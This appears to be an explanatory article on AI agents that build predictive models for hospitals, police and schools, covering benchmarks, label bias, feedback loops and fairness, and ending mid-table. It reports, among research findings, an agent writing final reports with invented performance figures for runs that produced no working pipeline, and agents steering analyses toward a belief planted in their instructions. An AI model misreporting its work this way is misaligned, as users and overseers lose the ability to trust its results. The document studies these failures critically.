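# Predictive models built by AI agents for medicine, policing and education: the risks of unreviewed code and the checks needed before use

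## How an AI agent turns a request into a predictive model

A predictive model is a computer program that takes recorded facts about a case and estimates something not yet known. Hospitals use such models to predict which patients will get worse, police forces use them to predict where the next burglary will happen, and schools use them to predict which students will drop out. Building one used to take a data scientist. Now a machine-learning agent, a language model that writes, runs and revises code in a loop, can build one from a dataset and a request in plain words. A doctor or school official can have a working model the same day without consulting a data scientist.

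That convenience also creates a risk. If the person who asked for the model can't read the code, and nobody else looks at it, the model goes into use as unreviewed code, meaning code that no one competent in both statistics and the field has checked. The code may be fine, or it may rest on a mistake that a specialist would have spotted in a minute. Someone who doesn't read the code would see little difference, because either way the agent delivers a program that runs and a score that looks good.

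### The vocabulary, with one hospital

Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients will return within 30 days of going home. It has a few nurses who can phone patients after discharge, and it wants them to call those most likely to return.

The label is the outcome the model learns to predict, which here is whether the patient came back within 30 days. The features are the inputs, such as age, diagnosis, blood results and the number of stays in the past year. The pipeline is the whole program that turns raw records into predictions, and the model is often a small part of it. The program cleans the tables, chooses the features, fits the model and scores new patients.

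To build a predictive model, an AI agent divides the records of past patients into three groups. The model learns from the training data. The agent uses the validation data to choose between candidates. For example, it might fit five versions on the training data and keep the one that does best on the validation data. It sets the test data aside until the end and uses them only to evaluate the chosen version. This third group is necessary because when an agent tries two hundred versions and keeps the best, that version's validation score is partly due to luck. The agent can measure how much only by testing the version on records that played no role in the choice.

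Choosing the best model requires a numerical measure. A common one is AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who came back than to a random patient who did not. For example, a model might give risks of 0.8 and 0.3 to two patients who came back, and 0.5 and 0.1 to two who did not. Of the four possible pairs of one returning and one non-returning patient, the model ranks three correctly and one incorrectly (0.3 against 0.5), so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the risks, so dividing every risk by ten would leave it at 0.75, even though the hospital would then expect hardly any patients to come back.

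### From request to script

The agent AIDE, from the company Weco AI, has a design simple enough to follow by hand. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat the building of a model as a search through possible scripts. With the hospital's request, the search would go like this:

1. The language model gets the request and a short preview of the data, with little more in it than the number of rows and the names of the columns.
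2. It drafts a brief plan and then a single Python program that carries the plan out. The program divides the records into training and validation data, fits a model and prints a validation score.
3. AIDE runs the program. If it crashes, the language model gets the error message and attempts a repair, up to a set number of times.
4. If the program runs, AIDE stores it along with its score.
5. AIDE picks a stored program, usually the best so far, and asks the language model for exactly one change, perhaps a different way of filling gaps in the blood results. Then it runs the new version.
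6. When the attempts run out, AIDE returns the program with the best validation score.

In symbols, the agent looks for s* = argmax h(s), where s is a script and h(s) is its validation score. The only feedback from running a script is whether it crashed and, if it didn't, its score. Anything the hospital cares about that doesn't change the score doesn't affect the search. A script that misreads a date column but still runs is stored like any other, and if the misreading happens to raise the score, AIDE will build on it. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026), a survey of agents that work with data, uses the term "silent failure" for a job that ends without an error message but with wrong or incomplete output.

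The scripts also get longer. Jiang and colleagues, using GPT-4 Turbo as the language model, found that the code grew steadily more complex after the first step or so, so a reviewer would have to read one of the harder versions. Most tasks cost under $1.50 in language-model fees at early-2024 prices.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MLZero*, built a more complex system at Amazon, with nine agents, each a language model with its own job. Some sort and interpret the files in a folder. One works out the task, its constraints and how to measure success; another picks the software library; others write the code, run it and diagnose errors. The user's instructions are optional. Fang and colleagues advertise "zero human intervention" (their abstract says "minimal") and a "ready-to-use" model, and in their experiments they turned off the option for a person to comment between rounds. MLZero stops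 when it reaches a limit on attempts or once its code has run successfully, which rules out a crash but not other kinds of error.

The agent returns a script, its predictions and often a prose report. The report is the part a doctor will read, and its results can be invented. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, ran AIDE on a mix of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, and many of its scripts failed because of a fault in how AIDE launched them. Some runs finished without a single working pipeline, but AIDE still produced final reports for them, with summaries and invented performance figures. Someone who had only the report could not have known that the figures were invented. Richter and colleagues had to patch AIDE by hand to make sure that its pipelines ran. Those are old models and this was partly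 an ordinary bug, so the study doesn't show how often today's agents invent results.

### Choices the user never sees

Even when the code runs, a request such as "Build us a model of 30-day readmission" leaves most of the work unspecified, and the agent settles the details in the code it writes. It has to decide whether a patient who returns for a planned chemotherapy session counts as a readmission. It also has to decide how to treat patients who died at home in the second week, who can't come back and would otherwise be counted as successes. The script must also handle missing blood tests, which might mean that a record was lost or that no doctor thought the test necessary.

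People can settle some of these questions in advance. *DoctorAgents* (2026) used agents to build models that predict return to intensive care within seven days. Before the agents began, the researchers limited the data to adults and to each patient's first eligible stay, used only observations from before discharge, and excluded anyone who died before or at discharge. The agents then decided how to clean the measurements and how to summarize each patient's stay as inputs for a model. A hospital manager who types a two-sentence request leaves all of these decisions to the agent.

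An agent's written report conveys only some of the decisions in its code. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) matched code decisions to prose in 204 analyses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made of a single dataset, on whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. The prose conveyed about 64% of the decisions, and between 7 and 9% went unstated altogether. Reports by human teams working on the same question conveyed less, about 53%. These results come from one dataset, and the analyses estimated an effect rather than predicting outcomes for individuals. A human analyst can usually remember a decision and defend it when a colleague asks, but with an agent, someone has to know that there is a decision to ask about.

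In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of novices who made charts with ChatGPT, participants were often unaware that there had been a choice about how to process the data. Two of them got nearly identical line charts of film budgets and takings over the years, but with opposite trends, because ChatGPT had averaged each year's films in one chart and added them up in the other.

The wording of a request may also bias the agent's choices. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports on agents that were deliberately given opposing prior beliefs in their instructions. Given the same data and question, they reached different and often contradictory conclusions, because they tried different analyses and then favoured final ones that fitted the belief. A manager who mentions that the last model "flagged far too many people" might accidentally have a milder effect of the same kind, though nobody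 seems to have measured this.

### How good the agents are

The standard test of how well agents build predictive models is MLE-bench (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), which was assembled at OpenAI from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. Fourteen of the 75 are medical. For each competition, the agent gets the description and the data and has up to 24 hours to submit a file of predictions. It earns a medal if its score would have earned one in the original competition. Bronze requires a place in the top 10% if the competition had at least 1,000 teams, or in the top 40% if it had fewer than 250.

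In October 2024 the best combination, AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview, won medals in 16.9% of the competitions. The latest figure is 76.0%, from *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). This system keeps a written list of what seems to be holding the model back and tests one hypothesis at a time. It runs on Gemini 3.5 Flash, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as supervisor, and had 48 hours per competition. In the usual 24 hours it won medals in 70.7%, level with an earlier system on Claude Opus 4.7. These are single runs, so differences of a few points could be luck, but the rise over about two years is too large for luck to explain.

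A medal reflects only how well the agent's predictions match the answers. Apart from checks for cheating and plagiarism, no one assesses the pipeline. Chan and colleagues point out that they chose competitions with clear problem statements, clean and well-documented data, and a metric already fixed. The hospital's request has none of these. Fang and colleagues add that scripts written by people prepare each dataset before the agent gets it, which may make the agents look more capable than they are. Where Kaggle had never released its test data, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from part of the public training data, usually a tenth of it. A good score on such a set shows that the model works on more patients from the same source, which is weak evidence that it will work on next year's patients or at a hospital across town.

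Richter and colleagues also argue that one score per competition can't show whether an agent can balance accuracy against fairness, and that the data often lack what a fairness check needs. The melanoma competition's data, for instance, don't record skin tone. The benchmark doesn't measure how much expertise a user needs to get a good pipeline from an agent, either. Richter and colleagues doubt that outperforming most Kaggle teams makes a pipeline good enough for a clinic, and this doubt seems right, since Kaggle's medal thresholds depend on how many teams entered.

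In October 2026, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well language models choose experiments, separately from how well they code. The model under test proposed experiments and saw the validation results, while a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and withheld the test scores. On seven AI research tasks (it refused an eighth), Claude Opus 5.5 was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt from 24 recruited experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), measured by the computing time needed to reach the same score. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks, such as training language models, to give quick, checkable feedback, whereas feedback on a readmission model takes at least a month. Still, a lack of model-building skill is no longer a plausible explanation for the poor models that agents build.

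### No special product needed

AIDE, MLZero and Pro² Agent are all elaborate programs, called harnesses, wrapped around a language model. If the harness supplied the skill, a hospital could govern how agents build predictive models by governing a handful of products. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested whether it does at EPFL and Apple by holding the language model, hardware and time fixed and varying the rest.

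The first step, giving a language model a coding environment where it could open files, run commands and fix its own errors, had the largest effect. Strong models did far better in this environment than when they could only send back a script as text. Very little helped after that. Four strategies for searching among candidate solutions did not differ significantly in performance. Letting the agent delegate to helpers gave no gain, and neither did running three agents side by side. When the three could also message each other, the medal rate on a 14-task subset fell from 55.7% to 33.3%.

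Malena is a simplified agent that works in one long session with a few tools. It was compared with four published systems with more elaborate designs on 30 MLE-bench competitions. Using the open-weight model GLM 5.2 and 24 hours on one graphics processor, Malena won medals in 62.5% of the competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of the four. With the other strong models, Malena was either ahead or statistically level. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, one of the four systems had a better average than Malena, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

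Some evidence points the other way. Li, Liang and Raj (2026), who used agents to improve a search-ranking model at Meta, suggest in *MLE Agents* that the design of the loop matters as much as the language model inside it. This is an impression, since they say they never tried another model. Chen and colleagues compared their structured agent with a plain coding loop on 22 easier competitions, using the same Gemini models. After five solutions, the structured agent had medals in 66.7% of the competitions and the plain loop in 30.3%. But they measured progress by the number of solutions, whereas Brilliantov and colleagues measured it in hours, and the plain loop wrote its first solution in about two minutes, compared with eleven for the structured agent. Structure may well improve early attempts without improving the final result.

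Brilliantov and colleagues acknowledge that they may have tuned Malena more carefully than its rivals, that the competitions are public and may have been in the models' training data, and that some of the intervals are wide. Their results still support the modest claim that a plain session does no worse when the model is strong. The hospital's analyst therefore doesn't need to buy, install or even have heard of a machine-learning agent, because any good general coding agent can act as one when given a table of patients and asked for a predictive model.

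Money is not much of an obstacle either. A full-day Malena run on GLM 5.2 cost about $12 in language-model use, plus $24 to $85 for the processor. Hospital records are mostly tables, and building models from tables costs far less. In *Talking Trees* (Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues, 2025), a GPT-5 agent built decision trees (flowcharts of yes-or-no questions that end in a prediction) for 17 small tabular datasets. Each took at most ten minutes and cost at most 30 cents. The agent had access to the training and validation data but not the test data. Its trees beat those of the standard tree-building method on nearly every dataset, though less readable kinds of model still did better on most. The trees are easier to check for bias or leaks, but only if someone reads the finished tree and the agent's reasoning along the way.

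### The responsibility gap

Richter and colleagues call the resulting problem the responsibility gap. In fields like medicine, the people who use a model have a duty to oversee it. Whether the model is correct, robust, fair and lawful depends on choices made during data preparation, feature selection and training. An agent is meant to take over these stages, which are where users previously exercised oversight. People also tend to trust machine output more than they should. Richter and colleagues would welcome doctors building models informed by their own knowledge, but they doubt whether a doctor can get a sound model this way. The results of their first trial, on melanoma with 2025-era language models, were not encouraging.

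The project at Meta illustrates what expert review contributed before agents, because experts stayed involved. Li and colleagues let the agents (running on Claude Opus 4.8 in the main campaign) propose, code and train more than a thousand variants of the ranking model. Engineers decided what to optimise and where to search, and they reviewed the final model.

The first campaign scored candidates with a relative of AUC. The engineers found that this metric rewarded the model for predicting clicks that anyone could have predicted, so higher scores often failed to bring improvements with real users, and they replaced it. The hospital would face the same problem if a model earned an excellent AUC by picking out patients who already have a return appointment. An agent told to raise the AUC would keep that model. The engineers also stepped in after the agent had failed eight times in a row at the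 same kind of adjustment, and directed it to try something else.

Experts also notice when a result is too odd to be true, which is harder to write into a procedure. *Atlas* (2026), a study of researchers who work with agents, describes several such cases, including two errors that would not have stopped the code from running. One participant stumbled on a limit of 20 samples in an experiment that should have had 2,000. Another, a specialist in the field, investigated only because the result looked suspicious, and found that a single wrong "if" statement had made the whole experiment invalid.

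At Meta, the last check was a live trial in which one group of users got the new model and another got the old one. Search volume rose by 0.23%, but pages took longer to appear. The agent's own results had not shown this slowdown because speed was never part of the score. The engineers took the slowdown into account and launched the model.

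## What the records measure, and how predictions change them

To build a predictive model, an agent needs a column to predict. It can read the entries in that column, but it can't tell from them how they came about. In the hospital's table of past patients, a 0 under "readmitted" may mean that the patient stayed well at home, or that she got worse and went to another hospital. The test data records both cases as 0 too, so treating them as the same doesn't lower the model's test score.

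A proxy is a recorded quantity used in place of another. Nearly all labels are proxies to some extent, often harmlessly, but a proxy does harm when it is less accurate for some people than for others. A separate problem arises once the model is in use, because people act on its predictions, their actions change what is recorded later, and the next model learns from those records.

The evidence on both problems comes from models that people built, most of them before agents existed. It is relevant to agents because the same tables are still available, and someone who types a two-sentence request to an agent is less likely than a data scientist to ask where a column came from.

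### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product. They had unusually complete access to its inputs, its scores and the label it predicted, along with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

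The software gave each patient a risk score every year. A score in the top 3% put the patient forward for the programme automatically, and a score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider the programme for them. The researchers compared the number of active chronic conditions, such as diabetes and kidney failure, in Black and White patients with the same score. At the top 3% cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern.

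The software didn't use race as a feature. The gap came from the label, because the manufacturer had trained the software to predict how much each patient would cost in the coming year. It predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so anyone who checked it against its own label would have passed it. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore rate a Black patient as healthier than an equally sick White patient. All of these patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible causes of the difference in spending, including transport, demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and how doctors treat Black patients.

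The researchers simulated a fairer ranking to see how much this mattered. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. The share of Black patients among those put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation used how sick the patients turned out to be, which would not be known when ranking them.

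Their other experiment is closer to what a model builder could do. They trained three new models that differed only in the label, all without race as a feature, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each model put at highest risk.

| Label | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
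| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models are reasonable, and a developer could defend any of the labels. Yet the choice of label can nearly double the share of Black patients at the top of the list.

Doctors had the final say over who joined the programme, but their choices mostly didn't correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share of Black patients to 29.2%.

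The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, without changing the features or the training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They tested the new label on past records, and it was not yet in use when the study was published.

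A bad label can also make it a mistake to use all the available information. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* re-examines the same case to work out which features a model should include when its label is a distorted proxy. A feature may improve predictions of the proxy but worsen predictions of the outcome that matters. For example, a model trained on arrests will predict them better if it includes neighbourhood, partly because police patrol some places more than others, but neighbourhood may have little to do with who commits crimes. Leaving it out could make the model better even though the validation score would fall. AIDE chooses models by that score, so it would keep neighbourhood in.

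MLE-bench can't show whether a good agent would object to using health spending as the label, because each Kaggle competition names the column to predict and an agent gets no credit for questioning it. A current language model has very probably seen many accounts of the well-known Obermeyer study, and it might well raise the issue if a user asked it to predict health spending. That would be weak evidence that it would question a column nobody has written about, such as one hospital's code for "patient declined follow-up".

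Software can help compare candidate labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* presents a method called AEquity, which compares how readily a model learns a given label for different groups. The researchers found that 1,024 patient records, half from Black and half from White patients, were enough for AEquity to identify the least biased of the same three candidate labels. An agent could run a check like this in minutes. Somebody would still have to think of the alternative labels, and in many datasets a person who knows the field has to construct the better label from other columns.

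### Predictions that make themselves true

The spending software's errors about patients came from existing records. A model can also worsen the outcomes of the patients it scores, and those outcomes then make its predictions look accurate.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that offers radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for patients likely to live long enough to benefit. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. It correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre now withholds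 the treatment from patients it would have helped and gives it to those who get little from it.

In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Of the slow group, 60 would survive six months whether or not they had radiotherapy. Of the fast group, 40 would survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it.

While everyone gets treatment, the model's AUC is 0.60, counting a pair with the same type of tumour as half right. After the centre adopts the model, 20 more people die, all in the group the model had marked as having a poor outlook. These deaths widen the gap in death rates between the two groups, which raises the AUC to 0.71. An administrator who watched only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

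Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this happens under fairly ordinary conditions. Suppose doctors used to treat everyone, the mix of patients stays the same, and the hospital now treats only the group with the better predicted outcome. If the treatment harms neither group and helps the one that loses it, patients in that group will do worse and the AUC will not fall. This result holds however accurate the model was on the old records, so even an excellent score at another hospital would not rule out the harm. In their numerical experiments, the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1 without extreme assumptions about how well the treatment worked.

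A change in calibration doesn't show whether a model has helped or harmed patients. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. In the radiotherapy example, calibration gets worse because fewer patients with fast-growing tumours survive than the model predicted. But it would also get worse if the model had helped patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model which changes treatment can stay calibrated only if the changes have no effect on the outcome, so a hospital that requires stable calibration would rule out models that improve outcomes as well as models that worsen them.

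The proofs cover a simple setting with two groups of patients, where the old policy was to treat everyone or no one. They show that a model can score well after launch and still cause harm, but the study uses no patient data and doesn't estimate how often this happens in real hospitals.

The hospital that wants to predict readmissions has the same problem in reverse. If the nurses' calls work, the patients at highest risk come back less often, so the model's predictions look less accurate and its AUC drops. The hospital might then scrap a model that was helping to keep people well. Or it might ask an agent to build a new one from the past year's records. The agent would find that patients with heart failure and five previous stays were readmitted less often than expected. It could reasonably give them a lower risk, and the nurses would then stop calling them. To avoid this, the hospital would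 need to include a column in the table that shows who got a call, and make sure the agent knew what the column meant.

Wrong predictions are especially hard to detect in intensive care, because no one can observe whether a patient who didn't get life support would have survived with it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a possible rule that denies ECMO (a treatment in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood) to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Patients whose lungs fail after a stem-cell transplant might fall below that line. Once they stop getting ECMO, their survival may get worse, and even if the technology improves, the records will contain no such patients who benefited from it.

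*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that an earlier prediction influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. This could work where doctors often overrule the model, but if they always follow it, there are no such patients to learn from. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a randomised trial in which some clinicians have access to the model and others don't, because it compares patients' outcomes and doesn't depend on the model's score.

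### Crime as police record it

Police data are a doubtful measure of crime, and predictions based on them strongly affect the data collected later. Police records include only the incidents that residents reported or officers came across, not all the crimes in a city. Arrests are a less direct measure still, because they depend on whom the police stop and what they choose to enforce.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where people used drugs. They made the estimate by combining a synthetic population of the city with public health surveys. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) reused the data in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* and compared two areas. The area with the most police records had 609 recorded drug incidents, and another area, which they picked at random, had 7. The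 estimated number of drug-use incidents per day was 3.69 in the first area and 2.36 in the second. Police had therefore recorded 87 times as many incidents in the first area, where estimated drug use was about 1.6 times as high.

Lum and Isaac fed the police records into the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to US police forces. The algorithm would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, even though it used only the place and time of past incidents and no information about race.

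PredPol replied, in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it didn't forecast drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a fair point, since victims report most burglaries and car thefts themselves, and records of those crimes should therefore depend less on where officers go. Another objection was that PredPol learned from crime reports, not arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG)'s *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports, which the article had described loosely for a general audience. Crime reports can evidently have much the same bias as arrest records.

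#### How the loop works

In a hypothetical city, two districts have the same amount of crime. By chance, the police start with 51 records from the first and 49 from the second. Each day they send their only patrol to the district with more records. The patrol finds and logs one incident wherever it goes.

On the first day, the patrol goes to the first district, which then has 52 records. It returns every day, and after 100 days the first district has 151 records and the second has 49. The police now appear to have strong evidence that the first district has three times as much crime as the second, but this difference results entirely from the first district starting with two more records.

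An agent could use this table to build a model that always predicts the first district, and the model would be right every day because every new incident in the table was recorded there. It would also be right on the last 20 days if the agent set them aside as test data. No split of the records into training, validation and test data can reveal the mistake, because the patrol never went to the second district and so recorded no new incidents there.

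The results depend heavily on the rule for sending the patrol. Ensign and colleagues studied a less extreme rule, which picks a district at random in proportion to its records. If two districts have 51 and 49 records, the patrol goes to the first with a probability of 51%. They modelled this as an urn that holds one ball per record, coloured by district. The colour of the ball drawn decides where the patrol goes, and an incident found there adds another ball of that colour.

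If crime is equal in the two districts, each district's share of patrols eventually settles at a level that depends on chance, and the police never learn that the crime rates are equal. If the districts start with 51 and 49 records, the first usually ends up with between about 41% and 61% of the patrols. If they start with one record each, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

The gentler rule also creates a runaway feedback loop if crime rates differ even slightly. Ensign and colleagues prove that when a visit finds crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the second district will get all of the patrols in the long run, though its share of the crime would justify only about 52%.

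#### What weakens it

Reports from residents reduce the distortion, because they come in whether or not a patrol is there. In the example with 51 and 49 records, suppose that residents of each district also report one incident a day. After 100 days the districts have 251 and 149 records, so the first seems to have 1.7 times as much crime instead of three times, but the patrol still goes to the first district every day.

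Under the gentler rule, the long-run split depends on how much of the data comes from patrols. Let a and b be the crime rates in a quieter and a busier district, and let w be the weight of incidents that patrols discover, with 1 − w for those that residents report. If both kinds of record follow the true crime rates, the quieter district's long-run share of patrols, x, is the solution between 0 and 1 of

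w(b − a)x² − [w(b − a) + (1 − w)(a + b)]x + (1 − w)a = 0.

The two Oakland areas with the most records have estimated rates of 2.82 and 3.69 incidents a day. Dividing patrols in proportion to these rates would send 57% of them to the busier area. The formula sends 60% there if patrols' findings and residents' reports count equally, 78% if patrols' findings have nine tenths of the weight, and 100% if there are no reports from residents. The distortion is therefore modest for crimes that victims usually report and severe for crimes that officers mostly discover themselves.

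Ensign and colleagues also propose filtering the data that goes into the forecasting software, without changing the software itself. If the patrol spends 90% of its time in one of two districts, the police should discard 90% of the incidents it finds there and 10% of those it finds in the other. The remaining incidents are then in proportion to the crime in each district. They tested this on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated years. The filtered forecasts were still noisy but stayed around the right split between the districts, while the unfiltered ones swung widely and didn't settle there.

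The filter needs some patrols in both districts, so it can't help a force that always patrols the district ranked highest. It also relies on residents reporting crime equally readily everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that they don't. If people in one neighbourhood have stopped calling the police, adjusting the patrol data won't recover the missing calls.

A person who gives such a table to an agent could help a good deal by asking for a column that shows whether a resident or an officer reported each incident, and for a record of where patrols went. Without this information, the agent can't apply the correction, even if it is otherwise able to.

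#### Current use

Outsiders know less about real deployments than about simulations. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, reported that there were few independent studies of predictive policing software because the companies hadn't released their raw data. It analysed real PredPol predictions, which Lum and Isaac didn't have, and found that the software predicted crime more often in Black, Latino and low-income neighbourhoods. PredPol, by then called Geolitica, stopped operating at the end of 2023.

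Other systems make predictions about people, such as the Chicago police's "Strategic Subject List" of residents whom an algorithm rated as likely to be involved in violence. The Oakland North article *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* describes a 22-year-old with no record of violence who learned he was on the list when an officer came to his door. European Union law now bans some predictions about individuals.

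The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the US Border Patrol collects number-plate data from cameras across the country and uses an algorithm to flag cars whose routes look suspicious. Police then stop and search some of the drivers. This could create a similar feedback loop. Officers search the cars that the algorithm flags, so most of the smuggling they find will be in flagged cars, and the agency will have little information about the rest. A high number of finds wouldn't show that the algorithm was choosing well unless officers also searched some cars at random for comparison.

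### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

If a model predicts that a student will probably drop out, the school is supposed to step in and prevent it, so the school wants the prediction to turn out wrong. It is difficult to tell from the scores alone whether they lead to help for the student.

The best evidence comes from Wisconsin, where the education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. Each year the system used more than 40 features to predict middle-school students' chances of graduating from high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 of these students. The scores ranked them fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk group.

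The label was graduation within four years, so a student who took five counted the same as one who left at 16. Because that outcome took years to observe, the model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 had to be trained on children who were in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016. Some of those children had already received risk scores. If their schools had used the scores to help them graduate, the new model would have rated similar children as lower risk.

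#### Errors that differ by race

The scores understated everyone's chance of graduating, but more so for White students. Among students who actually had an 80% chance, White students scored around 0.35 and non-White students around 0.6. A low score means high risk, so a school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would reach White students before non-White students who needed help just as much. The system was more accurate for non-White students, but that accuracy would put them further down the list for help.

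Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023), in *Inside the Black Box*, found a different pattern in college. They trained four common kinds of model on a national survey of people who were in tenth grade in 2002, to predict who would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of leaving school. The models were correct about 77% of the time. The errors below are for one of the four, a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

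| Group | Graduates whom the model expected to fail | Non-graduates whom the model expected to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 21% | 28% |
| White | 12% | 65% |
| Asian | 6% | 73% |

Which error matters depends on what the college does with the prediction. If it uses the model to decide whom to admit, a Black student who would have graduated is more likely to be rejected than a White student who would have graduated. If it uses the model to offer tutoring, mainly White and Asian students lose out, because the model misses most of the students in these groups who go on to fail. In Wisconsin, where the purpose was also to offer help, the ranking put White students first.

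A degree is a much better label than health spending because colleges record who earned one, but the disparity still appears. Part of it probably comes from the graduation rates in the data, which were about 56% for Black students and 72% for White students. A model that learns from those rates will tend to predict failure more often for Black students, including some who succeed. Gándara and colleagues also tried four standard methods for reducing such gaps. Some narrowed the gaps, but none removed them.

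So the direction of an error can't be guessed from the field or a previous study. If the data include race, an agent can easily produce the figures for each group, but someone has to say which error matters, and a request to "predict who will graduate" doesn't specify that.

#### Did the scores help?

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the Wisconsin scores helped students by comparing those just either side of the cut-off between the high-risk and moderate-risk labels. Comparing all high-risk students with everyone else wouldn't show this, because high-risk students were more likely to drop out anyway. In most cases, students with a predicted chance of graduating just under 75.5% were labelled high-risk, and those just over it moderate-risk. Students just either side of this cut-off are practically identical apart from the label their school sees. If the high-risk label brings useful help,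 those just below the cut-off should graduate more often than those just above it.

They did, by about 5 percentage points, but only 1,888 students were close enough to the line to be compared, so the 95% interval was wide, from −2 to 12. The label may have helped a lot or done nothing. The method also covers only students near the line, so it can't show what happened to those at much greater risk. Randomised trials elsewhere have been no more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues describe one in 73 schools across three Midwestern states. After a year, schools with an early-warning system had slightly less chronic absence and no measurable improvement in anything else.

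It is hard to say why the effect was so uncertain. About two thirds of districts logged in regularly to see the scores. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state didn't prescribe what schools should do with them, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did. One school might have responded to a score by providing a tutor while another did nothing.

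Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed scores for individual students. They built a model that used only information about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average income, and it identified students for extra help about as effectively as the full system. Wisconsin is so segregated that students in the same school have similar prospects, judging by the available data, and five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that directing help to whole schools or districts would also be a more practical way to raise graduation rates.

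The argument assumes that extra help works about equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. Tutoring might work that way, but help for teenagers who miss school to look after a parent wouldn't, so a school would need to know which students needed it. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against applying the result to places such as New York City, where residential patterns are different.

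For Wisconsin, though, the finding undermines the usual reason for wanting a better model. The state could already see which schools were in trouble, so a higher AUC for individual students would have added little. An official who asks an agent to predict which students will drop out will get a score for every student, and searching for a higher AUC would not lead the agent to suggest spending the money on five schools instead.

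## Protected characteristics and fairness in the code agents write

A table of patients, defendants or students often has columns for race, sex and age. These are protected characteristics, meaning the law restricts treating people differently because of them, and whoever builds a model from the table has to decide whether to use them as features. A data scientist who wasn't sure could ask a colleague or a lawyer. When an agent builds the model, it may make the decision in one line of code that lists the columns, and the person who asked for the model may never read that line.

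### Which columns language models choose

In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) tested what ten language models put in that line. They used seven public datasets and marked some attributes in each as sensitive, mostly following earlier fairness research.

| What the program should predict | Attributes counted as sensitive |
|---|---|
| Rate of violent crime in a community | Race, foreign-born |
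| Reoffending (the COMPAS data) | Race, sex, age |
| Income | Race, sex, age |
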